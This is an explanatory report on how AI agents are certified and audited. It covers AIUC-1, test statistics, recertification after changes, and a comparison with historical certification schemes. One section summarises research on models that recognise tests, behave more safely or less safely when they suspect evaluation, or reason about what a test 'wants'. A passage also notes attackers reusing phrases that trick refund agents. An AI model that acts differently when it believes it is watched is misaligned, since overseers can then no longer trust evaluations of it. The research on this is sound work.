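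STAR for AI extends the Cloud Security Alliance's registry of cloud services to AI. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to the Alliance's questions, so the entry is a self-declaration. Higher levels require outside assessment. The registry also lists AIUC-1 certificates, so a buyer who finds a company there has to check which kind of entry it has. The registry is still useful because anyone can look up a listed certificate without asking the seller, whereas SOC 2 has no such public list.

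The engineers' association IEEE runs an ethics programme called CertifAIEd, which certifies both AI products and people. According to IEEE, the exam and certificate for individuals cost $649, or $499 for members, and the preparation course costs extra. The personal certificate is meant for people such as developers, lawyers and insurance underwriters. It shows that someone has studied AI ethics, but not that their employer's agent meets ethical standards. If a company advertises that its staff are "CertifAIEd", customers could think that its product is certified too.

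### Promised audits, licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

All of these certificates are voluntary, and so is the main American commitment to outside audits. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts into effect an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

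These audits cover the companies that build the models, whereas AIUC-1 covers the products that other companies build with those models. An audit of Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't show whether a shop's refund agent had been given access to the wrong database. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish that a particular agent is under proper control.

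Some scholars want governments to go further and license the auditors. In the leading version, the state decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, which compete to certify that AI developers achieve those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has developed this idea as "regulatory markets". The government could revoke the licences, which would give it a power over lenient certifiers similar to the one browser makers have over certificate authorities.

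The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developer would still choose its own certifier. Vehicle inspectors in Chile, who also worked under government concessions, were lenient, which supports the objection. A licensing scheme could address this by assigning certifiers at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors.

The institute instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then lose their own money if they judged a developer's risk carelessly. AIUC makes a similar argument for itself, but under the institute's proposal the party judging the risk would also pay for the losses. In AIUC's case, as far as its arrangements are known, most of that money would come from the insurers behind it.

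Compulsory insurance also has limits. Insurers care about harm that leads to successful claims, so they have little reason to prevent damage that victims can't trace or that courts don't compensate. They can also misjudge a new risk. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. And no insurer could pay for the worst cases, such as an AI-enabled biological attack. For those, Trout and colleagues propose arrangements that include government support and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers.

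## What tests of an AI agent can show, and for how long

Insurers, certifiers and licensed verifiers would have to judge an AI agent largely by testing it. UL could test a household circuit breaker by passing a known current through it and timing how long it took to trip. But an agent has to handle whatever people type, and it acts through other software that may be in a different state each time. For this reason *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking agents in drug development, calls exhaustive testing generally infeasible. It recommends choosing test scenarios by risk, to cover typical and borderline cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare but serious failures. It also warns that an agent's later steps can build on an early mistake and produce a coherent but wrong result.

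### What 5,000 clean tests prove

If an agent completes 5,000 independent test tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 0.06%. An agent that fails a fraction p of the time has a (1 − p)^5,000 chance of completing them all, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. More generally, after n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 3 approximates −ln(0.05).

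| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 6 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Sixty failures in 100,000 tasks may be acceptable when an agent answers questions about opening hours, but not when it makes payments. A vendor can cheaply run thousands of tests on an agent, enough to show that ordinary mistakes are rare. But showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests without a disaster.

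The number of tests means little without the number of failures. ElevenLabs announced that its voice agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn their AIUC-1 certificate, but not how many they had failed. Five failures in 5,000 tests would raise the highest plausible failure rate to about 0.21%, from 0.06% with no failures. Even if the agents failed none, the categories average 417 tests each, and the failure rate in a category of that size could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on ElevenLabs' website, that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category, so buyers can ask to see them.

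The rule of three also works only if the tests are independent. A tester can make 5,000 tests by rewording 50 questions 100 times each. If the agent responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the tester has in effect run only 50 tests, and the true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers want to return a gift without a receipt, and the agent gets half of those cases wrong. Those errors alone give it a failure rate of 0.5%, but it could pass any number of tests that leave out such returns. Testers who choose unusually hard cases will find more faults, but they also need a random sample of real tasks to estimate the everyday failure rate.

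No sample of ordinary customers represents attackers. Someone who finds a sentence that makes a refund agent pay out will use it again and tell others, so a weakness that ordinary customers would trigger once in a million conversations can work on every attempt. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.06% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 45% chance of at least one success. A buyer therefore learns little about attacks from a percentage, and more from knowing who tried to break the agent, for how long and with what access. Even expert evaluators can miss a flaw for years, though, as they did with Infineon's chips.

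This would be fatal to a certificate that promised an agent nobody could trick. A certificate can more safely promise that a tricked agent can do only limited damage. AIUC gives the example of a refund agent whose payment tool has transaction limits, which testers try to exceed. If ordinary software blocks any refund over $200, the limit holds however persuasive the customer is, and sixty wrong refunds would cost the shop at most $12,000. The limit is also more like a fuse than the agent is, and testers can check it in much the same way.

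### What counts as a material change

Even an unchanged agent can give different answers to the same question. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reran a model on the same questions, changing only the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Between 4.0% and 6.8% of its final answers to maths questions changed. A second tester who repeats an auditor's work should therefore compare failure rates rather than individual answers, some of which will differ even if the auditor was honest.

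Updates add to this variation, sometimes in areas the developer didn't mean to change. In the same study, an update for medical questions changed whether the model refused 1.4% to 2.1% of 720 unsafe requests, compared with a background rate of 0.3% to 1.0%. This doesn't show that the model became less safe, since a change can go either way. But a certifier that retested only the medical answers would have missed these changes.

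Vendors can't always choose when to change models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Such a vendor has to stop its service or switch models quickly, even if its certificate covers only the old model.

In a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines a material change broadly, as any change that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard or an earlier assessment. Its ten groups of examples include a new model version, different instructions, another data source, wider permissions, a new kind of customer, and changes outside the agent, such as a new threat.

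The AIUC-1 standard lets the vendor decide which changes matter, though the vendor has to test those changes internally before release. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to confirm that independent audits happen at least once a year and cover material changes, such as new model architectures. Rewriting an agent's instructions could alter its behaviour as much as a new architecture would, but it would not obviously count as a material change.

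Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification. Davis and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act is similarly unclear about when a company that builds on someone else's model has modified it enough to take on legal duties.

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, requires requalification when a change affects the relationship between a tool's output and the certification objectives. If the applicant believes a change has no such effect, it must prove it. Under AIUC-1, the vendor would have to convince only its own approver that a change had no such effect.

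Precise rules still need someone to apply them. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses finding that Boeing had updated and deployed the control software without adequate review, and that pilots lacked training in handling the related errors.

### Certificates that lapse when the agent changes

Cancelling a certificate after every small edit would discourage vendors from fixing faults, as it can with the certified version of patched software. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, instead makes the consequence depend on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on the changed part:

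| How much the evidence relied on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose a vendor tested whether its agent pays only valid refunds. The payment tool is critical to that test, so a major change to the tool invalidates the evidence, while a major change to the greeting would need only a review. The table works only if someone other than the vendor can challenge the labels, because a vendor in a hurry has an incentive to call a change minor. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) leaves less to judgement. Each profile has an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that end it early, such as removing a critical safeguard.

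Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate that covers how much an agent does on its own. Their scale has five levels. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 4 the agent works alone but asks for approval when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency stop. An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and setting. The process would work like this:

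1. The developer gives the certifier a working agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent acts at a given level and no higher.
2. The certifier runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves that way.
3. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate that other developers, and other agents, can read. If not, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case.
4. When the agent or its setting changes, the developer has to renew the certificate by the same procedure, though the certifier may speed this up for minor updates.

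Feng and colleagues illustrate certificate renewal with an agent that gains a tool for editing a database. The old tests didn't cover the new situations in which it should ask for approval. Moving an unchanged agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also require renewal.

The proposal handles change better than a certificate with a fixed 12-month life, but it covers less. A bank would know from a level 4 certificate that the agent should ask before moving money, but not that it makes good decisions about everything else. Because the tests are only a sample, an agent that asked for approval in all 5,000 might still fail to ask in 60 of every 100,000 cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates, but they present the scheme as an untested idea.

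Any such rule also depends on someone noticing the change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes putting a fingerprint of the agent's tool list in its certificate, using the same kind of calculation as the public logs of website certificates. The system recalculates the fingerprint while the agent is running and refuses access if it doesn't match. For tools whose code is secret, however, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing the fingerprint.

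An unannounced change of model is harder to see from outside, but *CertClaim* (2026) tests whether a coding-agent service really runs the model it claims. On average, the test caught 97% of false claims at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest services. Three older methods wrongly flagged 15% to 20%. A certifier could use a test like this to detect a swap between audits without relying on the vendor to report it.

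### One certified platform and three million agents

ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on its certified platform. Limebear says that companies building on the platform start with up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements already met, so at least a quarter still depend on the customer. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its own agent separately in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests.

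An invented example shows why the customer's version needs its own assessment. A shop builds a refund agent on a certified platform and changes a few settings:

| | The agent that the certifier tested | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The current policy, which allows refunds for 30 days | The current policy and last year's, which allowed 90 days |
| Tools | Looks up orders | Looks up orders and pays refunds |
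| Human approval | An employee approves each refund | The agent pays up to $500 by itself |

Both agents use the same model and the same safeguard, which compares each answer with the shop's documents. When a customer asks for a refund after 80 days, the shop's agent finds support for it in the old policy, the safeguard lets the answer through, and the agent pays the refund, with every certified part working as it did in the test.

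AIUC advises banks that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured its own system properly. Few testers have looked at whole systems. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 publications they reviewed on auditing how AI systems fit together proposed a method instead of applying one.

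Certificates that cover several products raise a similar problem. UiPath announced that outside evaluators had tested a suite including three named products on more than 2,000 scenarios. A company that buys one of them needs to know how many scenarios involved that product. Certification is still possible, and Immobiliare.it managed it quickly, but a buyer has to ask whether the certificate covers the platform or the agent that will answer its customers.

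### Models that recognise a test

Unlike circuit breakers, some AI models can detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from a team that includes UK government researchers, measures how well leading models do this. It points out that detection can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, or badly because it has concluded that a simulation has no real consequences. A model that mistook a real system for a simulation could therefore cause harm.

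Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange tasks and 6% of tasks in which they kept acting as new information arrived. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests would make the model look safer than it is.

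But some scenarios may be so obviously dangerous that they look like tests and also make a model careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. The models rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the images were not realistic.

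Counting a model's written suspicions that it is being tested may miss suspicions it doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines models that recognise a test without saying so. It also summarises conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, doing the same had at most a small effect on the model's answers.

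*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The paper describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A certifier testing an agent built on another company's closed model normally has no access to that internal activity.

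*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

For most agents now on sale, an agent recognizing that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem than changes to the agent or the limited scope of the test. A shop's agent that invents a refund policy is making a mistake, and it has no obvious reason to make fewer during a test. Recognition is a greater danger when testers want to know whether a model would deliberately deceive people or evade its controls.

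### Which remedies people have tried

AIUC already repeats its tests every quarter, but a vendor that updates its agent the day after a test could run the new version for almost three months before the next one. Automated tests after every update would remove most of that delay, and they needn't be large. If an update raises the failure rate to 0.5%, 600 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that a security certificate should be "a live subscription rather than a snapshot" and show that the product is under continuous testing and repair. That would keep the certificate up to date, but it would certify only that someone is looking for faults in the product, which could still have many.

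Vendors also monitor agents in use. ElevenLabs says it applies automated checks to all calls and flags those that deviate from its criteria. Monitoring observes real tasks, so vendors don't have to imitate them, and it can cover far more tasks than testing can. If a monitor checks 100,000 tasks and finds no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.003%, or 0.006% if the monitor catches only half of the failures. But customers have already suffered the failures it finds. AIUC-1 requires vendors to keep logs, which help investigators after a failure, but leaves monitoring across its risk categories optional.

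Incident reporting would let one vendor's failure improve another vendor's tests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database, and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and accept anonymous reports of less serious ones. Other industries already share such information. Trout and colleagues credit a project that pooled medical malpractice claims with helping to reduce deaths sharply, and American aviation has a voluntary reporting system run by NASA. For AI agents, the shared database was still a recommendation in July 2026. It would help AIUC, which models its tests on known failures.

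Brundage and colleagues, who include AIUC's Dattani and Trout, propose that audits state how much confidence they justify. They designed their four AI Assurance Levels for the companies that develop the most advanced models:

| Level | What the auditors do | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Early pilots done |
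| 2 | Spend months examining systems and practices, interview staff and check that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Monitor continuously for years, with access to everything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Verify continuously, assuming the company may be trying to deceive them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

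An audit's level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, so a high-level audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers may misread the level as a safety grade, as they can with the assurance levels of the Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues say that even level 1 audits are more informative than self-assessment, but that these audits can't detect deliberate concealment and their conclusions have "a short half-life".

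These prices are far more than a small vendor with one customer-service agent could afford, but the level 3 feature most useful to such a vendor need not be expensive. A level 3 certificate automatically loses its status when something material changes, and an agent's certificate could do the same if it listed the model, tools and permissions that the testers examined and the vendor's software notified the certifier of every change.

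## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AIUC-1 launched in July 2025 and is less than a year and a half old. As far as the records show, none of the older schemes had faced a serious outside test at that age. In the table, an outside test means someone independent of the scheme found out whether its mark was right by buying samples, analysing data, investigating or breaking in.

| Scheme | Who issued the mark | Who demanded it | Evidence behind it | Years to first serious outside test | Who ran the test | What changed | Position now |
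|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL label | Laboratory founded by insurers | Insurers, then codes and inspectors | Tests of samples, factory visits | About 84 (1894–1978) | Consumer Product Safety Commission | New test procedures, nearly 400 breaker labels withdrawn | Listed company with rivals |
| TRUSTe seal | TRUSTe | Websites wanting to reassure visitors | Mostly members' own answers | 9 (1997–2006) | Edelman | Some members left, regulators acted years later | Owner became TrustArc in 2017 |
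| Energy Star | Two federal agencies | Government buyers, rebate programmes | Manufacturers' own figures | 17 (1992–2009) | GAO | Compulsory laboratory tests, yearly re-tests | 94% compliance in 2023 |
| Orange Book | Centre inside the NSA | Defence agencies | Officials' study of the design | About 15 (1983–late 1990s) | Independent researchers | Common Criteria replaced it, mainly for other reasons | Retired |
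| Common Criteria | National bodies | Governments, card issuers | Laboratory's check of the vendor's claims | 14 (1999–2013) | Cryptographers who broke Taiwanese smart cards | Repairs to particular chips | In use, with an EU version since 2025 |
| Website certificates | Certificate authorities | Browser makers | Check of who controls the address, yearly audits | About 16 (mid-1990s–2011) | A hacker, noticed by a user in Iran | Public logs, removal of careless authorities | In use, lifetimes falling to 47 days |
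| SOC 2 | Accounting firms | Large corporate customers | Accountant's tests, company's own description | 15 (2011–2026) | DeepDelver, using leaked reports | Closer peer review | Still demanded |
| BBA certificate for Reynobond | BBA | Housing projects | Test results the manufacturer chose to send | 9 (2008–2017) | Public inquiry after the Grenfell fire | Certificate withdrawn, regulator planned | Private certifiers continue |

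The median wait between a scheme's start and its first serious test was 15 years. Both dates are rough, because people can disagree about when a scheme began and which test counts as serious. UL's figure is the least certain, since rivals and insurers must have examined labelled goods before 1978 without publishing the results. Counting SOC 2 from its predecessor, SAS 70, would raise its wait from 15 years to 34.

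### Bernstein and Cashore's three phases

In 2007, the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore published the best-known scholarly account of how private certification comes to be accepted, which the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* reprinted in 2011. It is about schemes that use customers' buying power, rather than government authority, to change an industry. Their main example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental and social groups created in 1993 after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention.

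In the first phase, initiation, a company joins if the label seems worth more than it costs. Companies that already nearly meet the standard spend the least to join, so they join first. The early members of the forest scheme included small private owners and a few firms that wanted to stand apart from heavily criticised competitors. These companies had little to change, so the scheme did little for forests in this phase.

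In the second phase, building support, the scheme has to attract companies that are much further from meeting its requirements, and they want easier ones. Campaigners want stricter ones, because the early members have shown that companies can meet the existing ones. Suppose the label would earn each of 100 companies $100,000 a year, and complying would cost $50,000 a year for ten of them and $300,000 for the rest. The scheme can stay at ten members or weaken its requirements until the rest can comply for less than $100,000. It can grow without weakening them only if somebody makes the label worth more than $300,000 a year to the rest, which campaigners try to do by shaming or boycotting uncertified companies.

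Industry associations often respond by starting rival schemes with easier terms. Bernstein and Cashore noticed that these rivals then tend to copy the original. The Fair Labor Association, which grew out of a partnership in the American clothing industry, did not require outside audits at first. It introduced the requirement while competing with the Workers Rights Consortium.

The third phase is political legitimacy, which Bernstein and Cashore define as "the acceptance of shared rule by a community as appropriate and justified". Companies and campaigners still argue about the rules, but they do so inside the scheme and no longer threaten to leave. Since nearly every legitimate company belongs, the scheme can raise its requirements without giving outsiders an advantage. Bernstein and Cashore thought that reaching this phase would require forums where both sides exchange expert information,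 and enough influence for weaker participants to feel that the decisions are partly theirs. They said that no scheme had fully reached it and that they were not testing their argument.

### How well the phases fit

TRUSTe's start largely matched the first phase, with reputable founders and early members. It then faced the second phase's dilemma and kept its test easy, while the stricter BBBOnLine stayed small. Energy Star made its test harder in 2011 and still kept enough manufacturers. In terms of the example above, its label was already worth more to them than the cost of complying.

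UL came closest to the third phase. Even manufacturers who resented its inspectors stayed in the label service, but insurers' money and city codes were a large part of the reason. Browser makers likewise make certificate authorities comply by threatening to reject them. Entrust lost its place in Chrome whether or not it regarded Google as the right judge of its conduct.

This is only a weak objection to the theory, because Bernstein and Cashore excluded most schemes of this kind. They left out schemes run by governments, as Energy Star and the Orange Book were and the Common Criteria still is. They also left out standards that profit-seeking companies want anyway, such as accounting rules, and SOC 2 is arguably one of those. Their theory is most useful here for its account of the pressure to weaken requirements as a scheme grows, which any private certifier with fee-paying clients can expect.

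Bernstein and Cashore's phase model is less useful for judging whether a mark deserves its acceptance. They borrow the idea that people who accept an institution as legitimate let its decisions replace their own evaluation. David Jones did this when he copied the BBA's list of fire tests into LABC's certificate for K15. By the third phase, many more people would do the same, so a mistake would spread further.

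### Whether scrutiny comes first

In most of these cases, people relied on the mark long before an outsider scrutinised it. Manufacturers were using millions of UL labels a month by the 1920s, governments were already buying and subsidising Energy Star appliances when GAO submitted its invented products for certification, and customers took SAS 70 reports as proof of security. This differs from Zeltser's view that new certifications "earn credibility through cycles of scrutiny".

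Zeltser could fairly reply that much scrutiny leaves no public record. Fire insurers watched UL from the start, and some corporate buyers turned DeepDelver's company away. Such scrutiny probably explains some of the trust UL earned, but it did not stop thousands of other buyers from accepting reports like those in the Delve leak.

His proposition better describes what happened after the first outside test, and then only for some schemes. Energy Star's managers brought in compulsory testing, and browser makers responded to DigiNotar, Symantec and eMudhra in turn. Edelman's study of TRUSTe was at least as thorough as GAO's investigation of Energy Star, yet TRUSTe kept selling seals and, according to the FTC, skipping annual reviews.

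Some scrutiny came only after harm, as with Omega's sprinklers, DigiNotar's false certificates and the cladding at Grenfell Tower. Other problems were found without harm prompting the search, as when GAO tested Energy Star at a senator's request and academic researchers found the ROCA vulnerability.

### Credibility and accuracy

A mark is credible if people believe it and accurate if what it certifies is true, and the cases include every combination. Energy Star today is reasonably credible and accurate. The Reynobond certificate was credible but inaccurate. BBBOnLine's seal may have been accurate, but it never became common. Gujarat's old pollution audits were neither credible nor accurate, but factories filed them because a court required them.

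A scheme's reputation and its reliability can move in opposite directions for a while, because a scheme that publishes its failures looks worse than one that hides them. A buyer who compared website certificates and SOC 2 reports by their public records of mistakes would wrongly trust SOC 2 reports more, because fewer of their failures become public.

### Five conditions, tested on every case

Five features come up repeatedly as explanations for why a scheme lasts. The table marks whether each scheme had them.

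| Scheme | Relying party loses money or refuses the mark | Checks after issue | Public results | Certificates withdrawn | Overseer separate from certifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL before 1930 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little recorded | No | Believed, and probably deserved it |
| TRUSTe | No | Partly | Partly | Rarely | No | Kept selling, members worse than average |
| Energy Star before 2011 | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | No | Believed, easy to cheat |
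| Energy Star since 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Believed, mostly accurate |
| Orange Book | Partly | Partly | Partly | None known | No | Few willing buyers |
| Common Criteria | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely for flaws | Yes | Lasted, missed serious flaws |
| Website certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repaired several times |
| SOC 2 | Sometimes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Demanded everywhere, accuracy unknown |
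| BBA certificates | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Not until 2019 for Reynobond | Yes | Believed and wrong |

UL's insurers and today's browser makers are good examples of a relying party with something to lose. Energy Star before 2011 is not. Governments were spending heavily on labelled products, but the officials who processed applications were not spending their own money, and the programme approved a petrol-powered alarm clock. The stake has to belong to whoever decides which marks to accept. It doesn't have to be money, since browser makers lose little when a certificate is false but can refuse the next one.

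**Checks after issue.** Nearly every scheme promised to keep checking after it issued a certificate, but these checks missed Federal Pacific's cheating and the EUCLEAK flaw. Checks have worked better when the certified company could not prepare for them. For example, Energy Star's certifiers take samples from shops, and Gujarat's back-checkers arrived unannounced. Even these checks would miss a flaw that the test method doesn't look for.

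TRUSTe's seal survived Edelman's findings, so making results public isn't enough by itself. But secrecy does seem to have protected bad work in SOC 2.

**Certificates withdrawn.** EPA disqualifies dozens of models a year, whereas TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a seal. Withdrawals may be more a result of a scheme's health than a cause of it, since a certifier has to find bad products before it can remove them. A scheme with no withdrawals might also have excellent members, but Edelman's data rule that out for TRUSTe.

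**A separate overseer** has the weakest record of the conditions. UKAS oversaw the BBA, national bodies oversee Common Criteria laboratories, and accountants have peer review, but the worst certificates got through all of them. UL, which had no outside overseer in its early decades, seems to have done better. Overseers have been more effective when they judged individual marks, as the EPA and the browser makers do, than when they reviewed a certifier's procedures.

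TRUSTe, SOC 2 and the BBA kept their customers for years while missing several of the five conditions, so the conditions don't explain why people believe a mark. They better explain which schemes corrected their mistakes. In the two schemes that clearly did, outsiders could get evidence about individual products or certificates, and that evidence reached someone who could remove the product or certificate and earned no fee from its holder. Even with all five conditions in place, eMudhra's weak keys lasted 18 months.

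### Why a few well-known cases prove little

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only nine rows. The two schemes that score best have all five conditions, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. The scores also involve judgement. Someone stricter about "partly" could reasonably mark SOC 2 as having no useful checks after issue.

These schemes are also the ones that left records, usually because they became large or because something went badly wrong. A strict scheme that attracted 40 clients and closed after three years would have left almost nothing to study. BBBOnLine is the closest example, and it appears in the literature mostly because Edelman used it as a comparison. If many strict schemes closed this way, the conditions could improve accuracy but make a scheme less likely to survive, and a list of famous schemes would not reveal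 this. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence on accuracy, but it did not test whether a voluntary scheme with such rules would find customers.

### AIUC-1 against the five conditions

| Condition | AIUC-1 in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Relying party loses money or refuses the mark | Cannot yet be judged |
| Checks after issue | Met on paper |
| Public results | Not met |
| Certificates withdrawn | Cannot yet be judged |
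| Overseer separate from certifier | Not met |

An insurer that covers an agent would lose money if the agent's certificate was bad, but ElevenLabs has the only policy that AIUC has publicised widely. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), a report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in conventional policies that were largely not priced for it. Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, which AIUC sells. If the figure is roughly right, insurers have a reason to ask for certificates, but few can be doing so if they haven't noticed the risk.

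Corporate buyers are the other candidates. AIUC's consortium of security executives, which helps shape the standard, grew from more than 60 members in February 2026, when Schellman became an auditor, to more than 250 by the time KPMG joined that summer. KPMG also named Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the companies with certified products. That is fast growth for a scheme in Bernstein and Cashore's first phase, but it would count for more if a member had publicly turned down a supplier for lacking the certificate.

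AIUC's quarterly tests meet the second condition better than most older schemes did at the start. A buyer should still ask whether the vendor knows when each test is coming, and whether AIUC tests the agent that customers use or a copy set up for testing.

Test results mostly stay with the vendor. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, whose own agent is certified, says that the certified company receives the certificate, a full audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website. Since June 2026, companies in the public STAR registry have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Adding it is optional, so the registry isn't a complete list of certified agents, and if a mark disappeared, readers could not tell why from the registry alone. Outside researchers could still test many certified agents, an advantage SOC 2's critics lacked, because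 these agents answer questions from the public. Edelman's source tested websites in much the same way.

No withdrawal of an AIUC-1 certificate seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence of anything so far, because most holders received their certificates in 2026 and have not reached their first renewal. If AIUC-1's failure rate were 6%, as Energy Star found for its own products in 2023, there would be a 29% chance of no failures among 20 agents. A clean record among several hundred agents would be harder to attribute to chance, and without published results it would start to resemble TRUSTe's record.

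On the last condition, AIUC still accredits the auditors itself, and Sensiba described itself in November as one of only a few firms AIUC had accredited. National accreditation bodies oversee some of the auditors, but for other work. The British certification company BSI, which is unrelated to the German agency with the same initials, audits only the operational controls for AIUC-1. The triple accreditation it advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* is for ISO/IEC 42001, but a buyer reading quickly could think it also covers AIUC-1.

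The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the AICPA's partnership with AIUC as a joint offering that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2, so the partnership could make AIUC-1 a routine requirement before any outsider has tested the agents that hold it.
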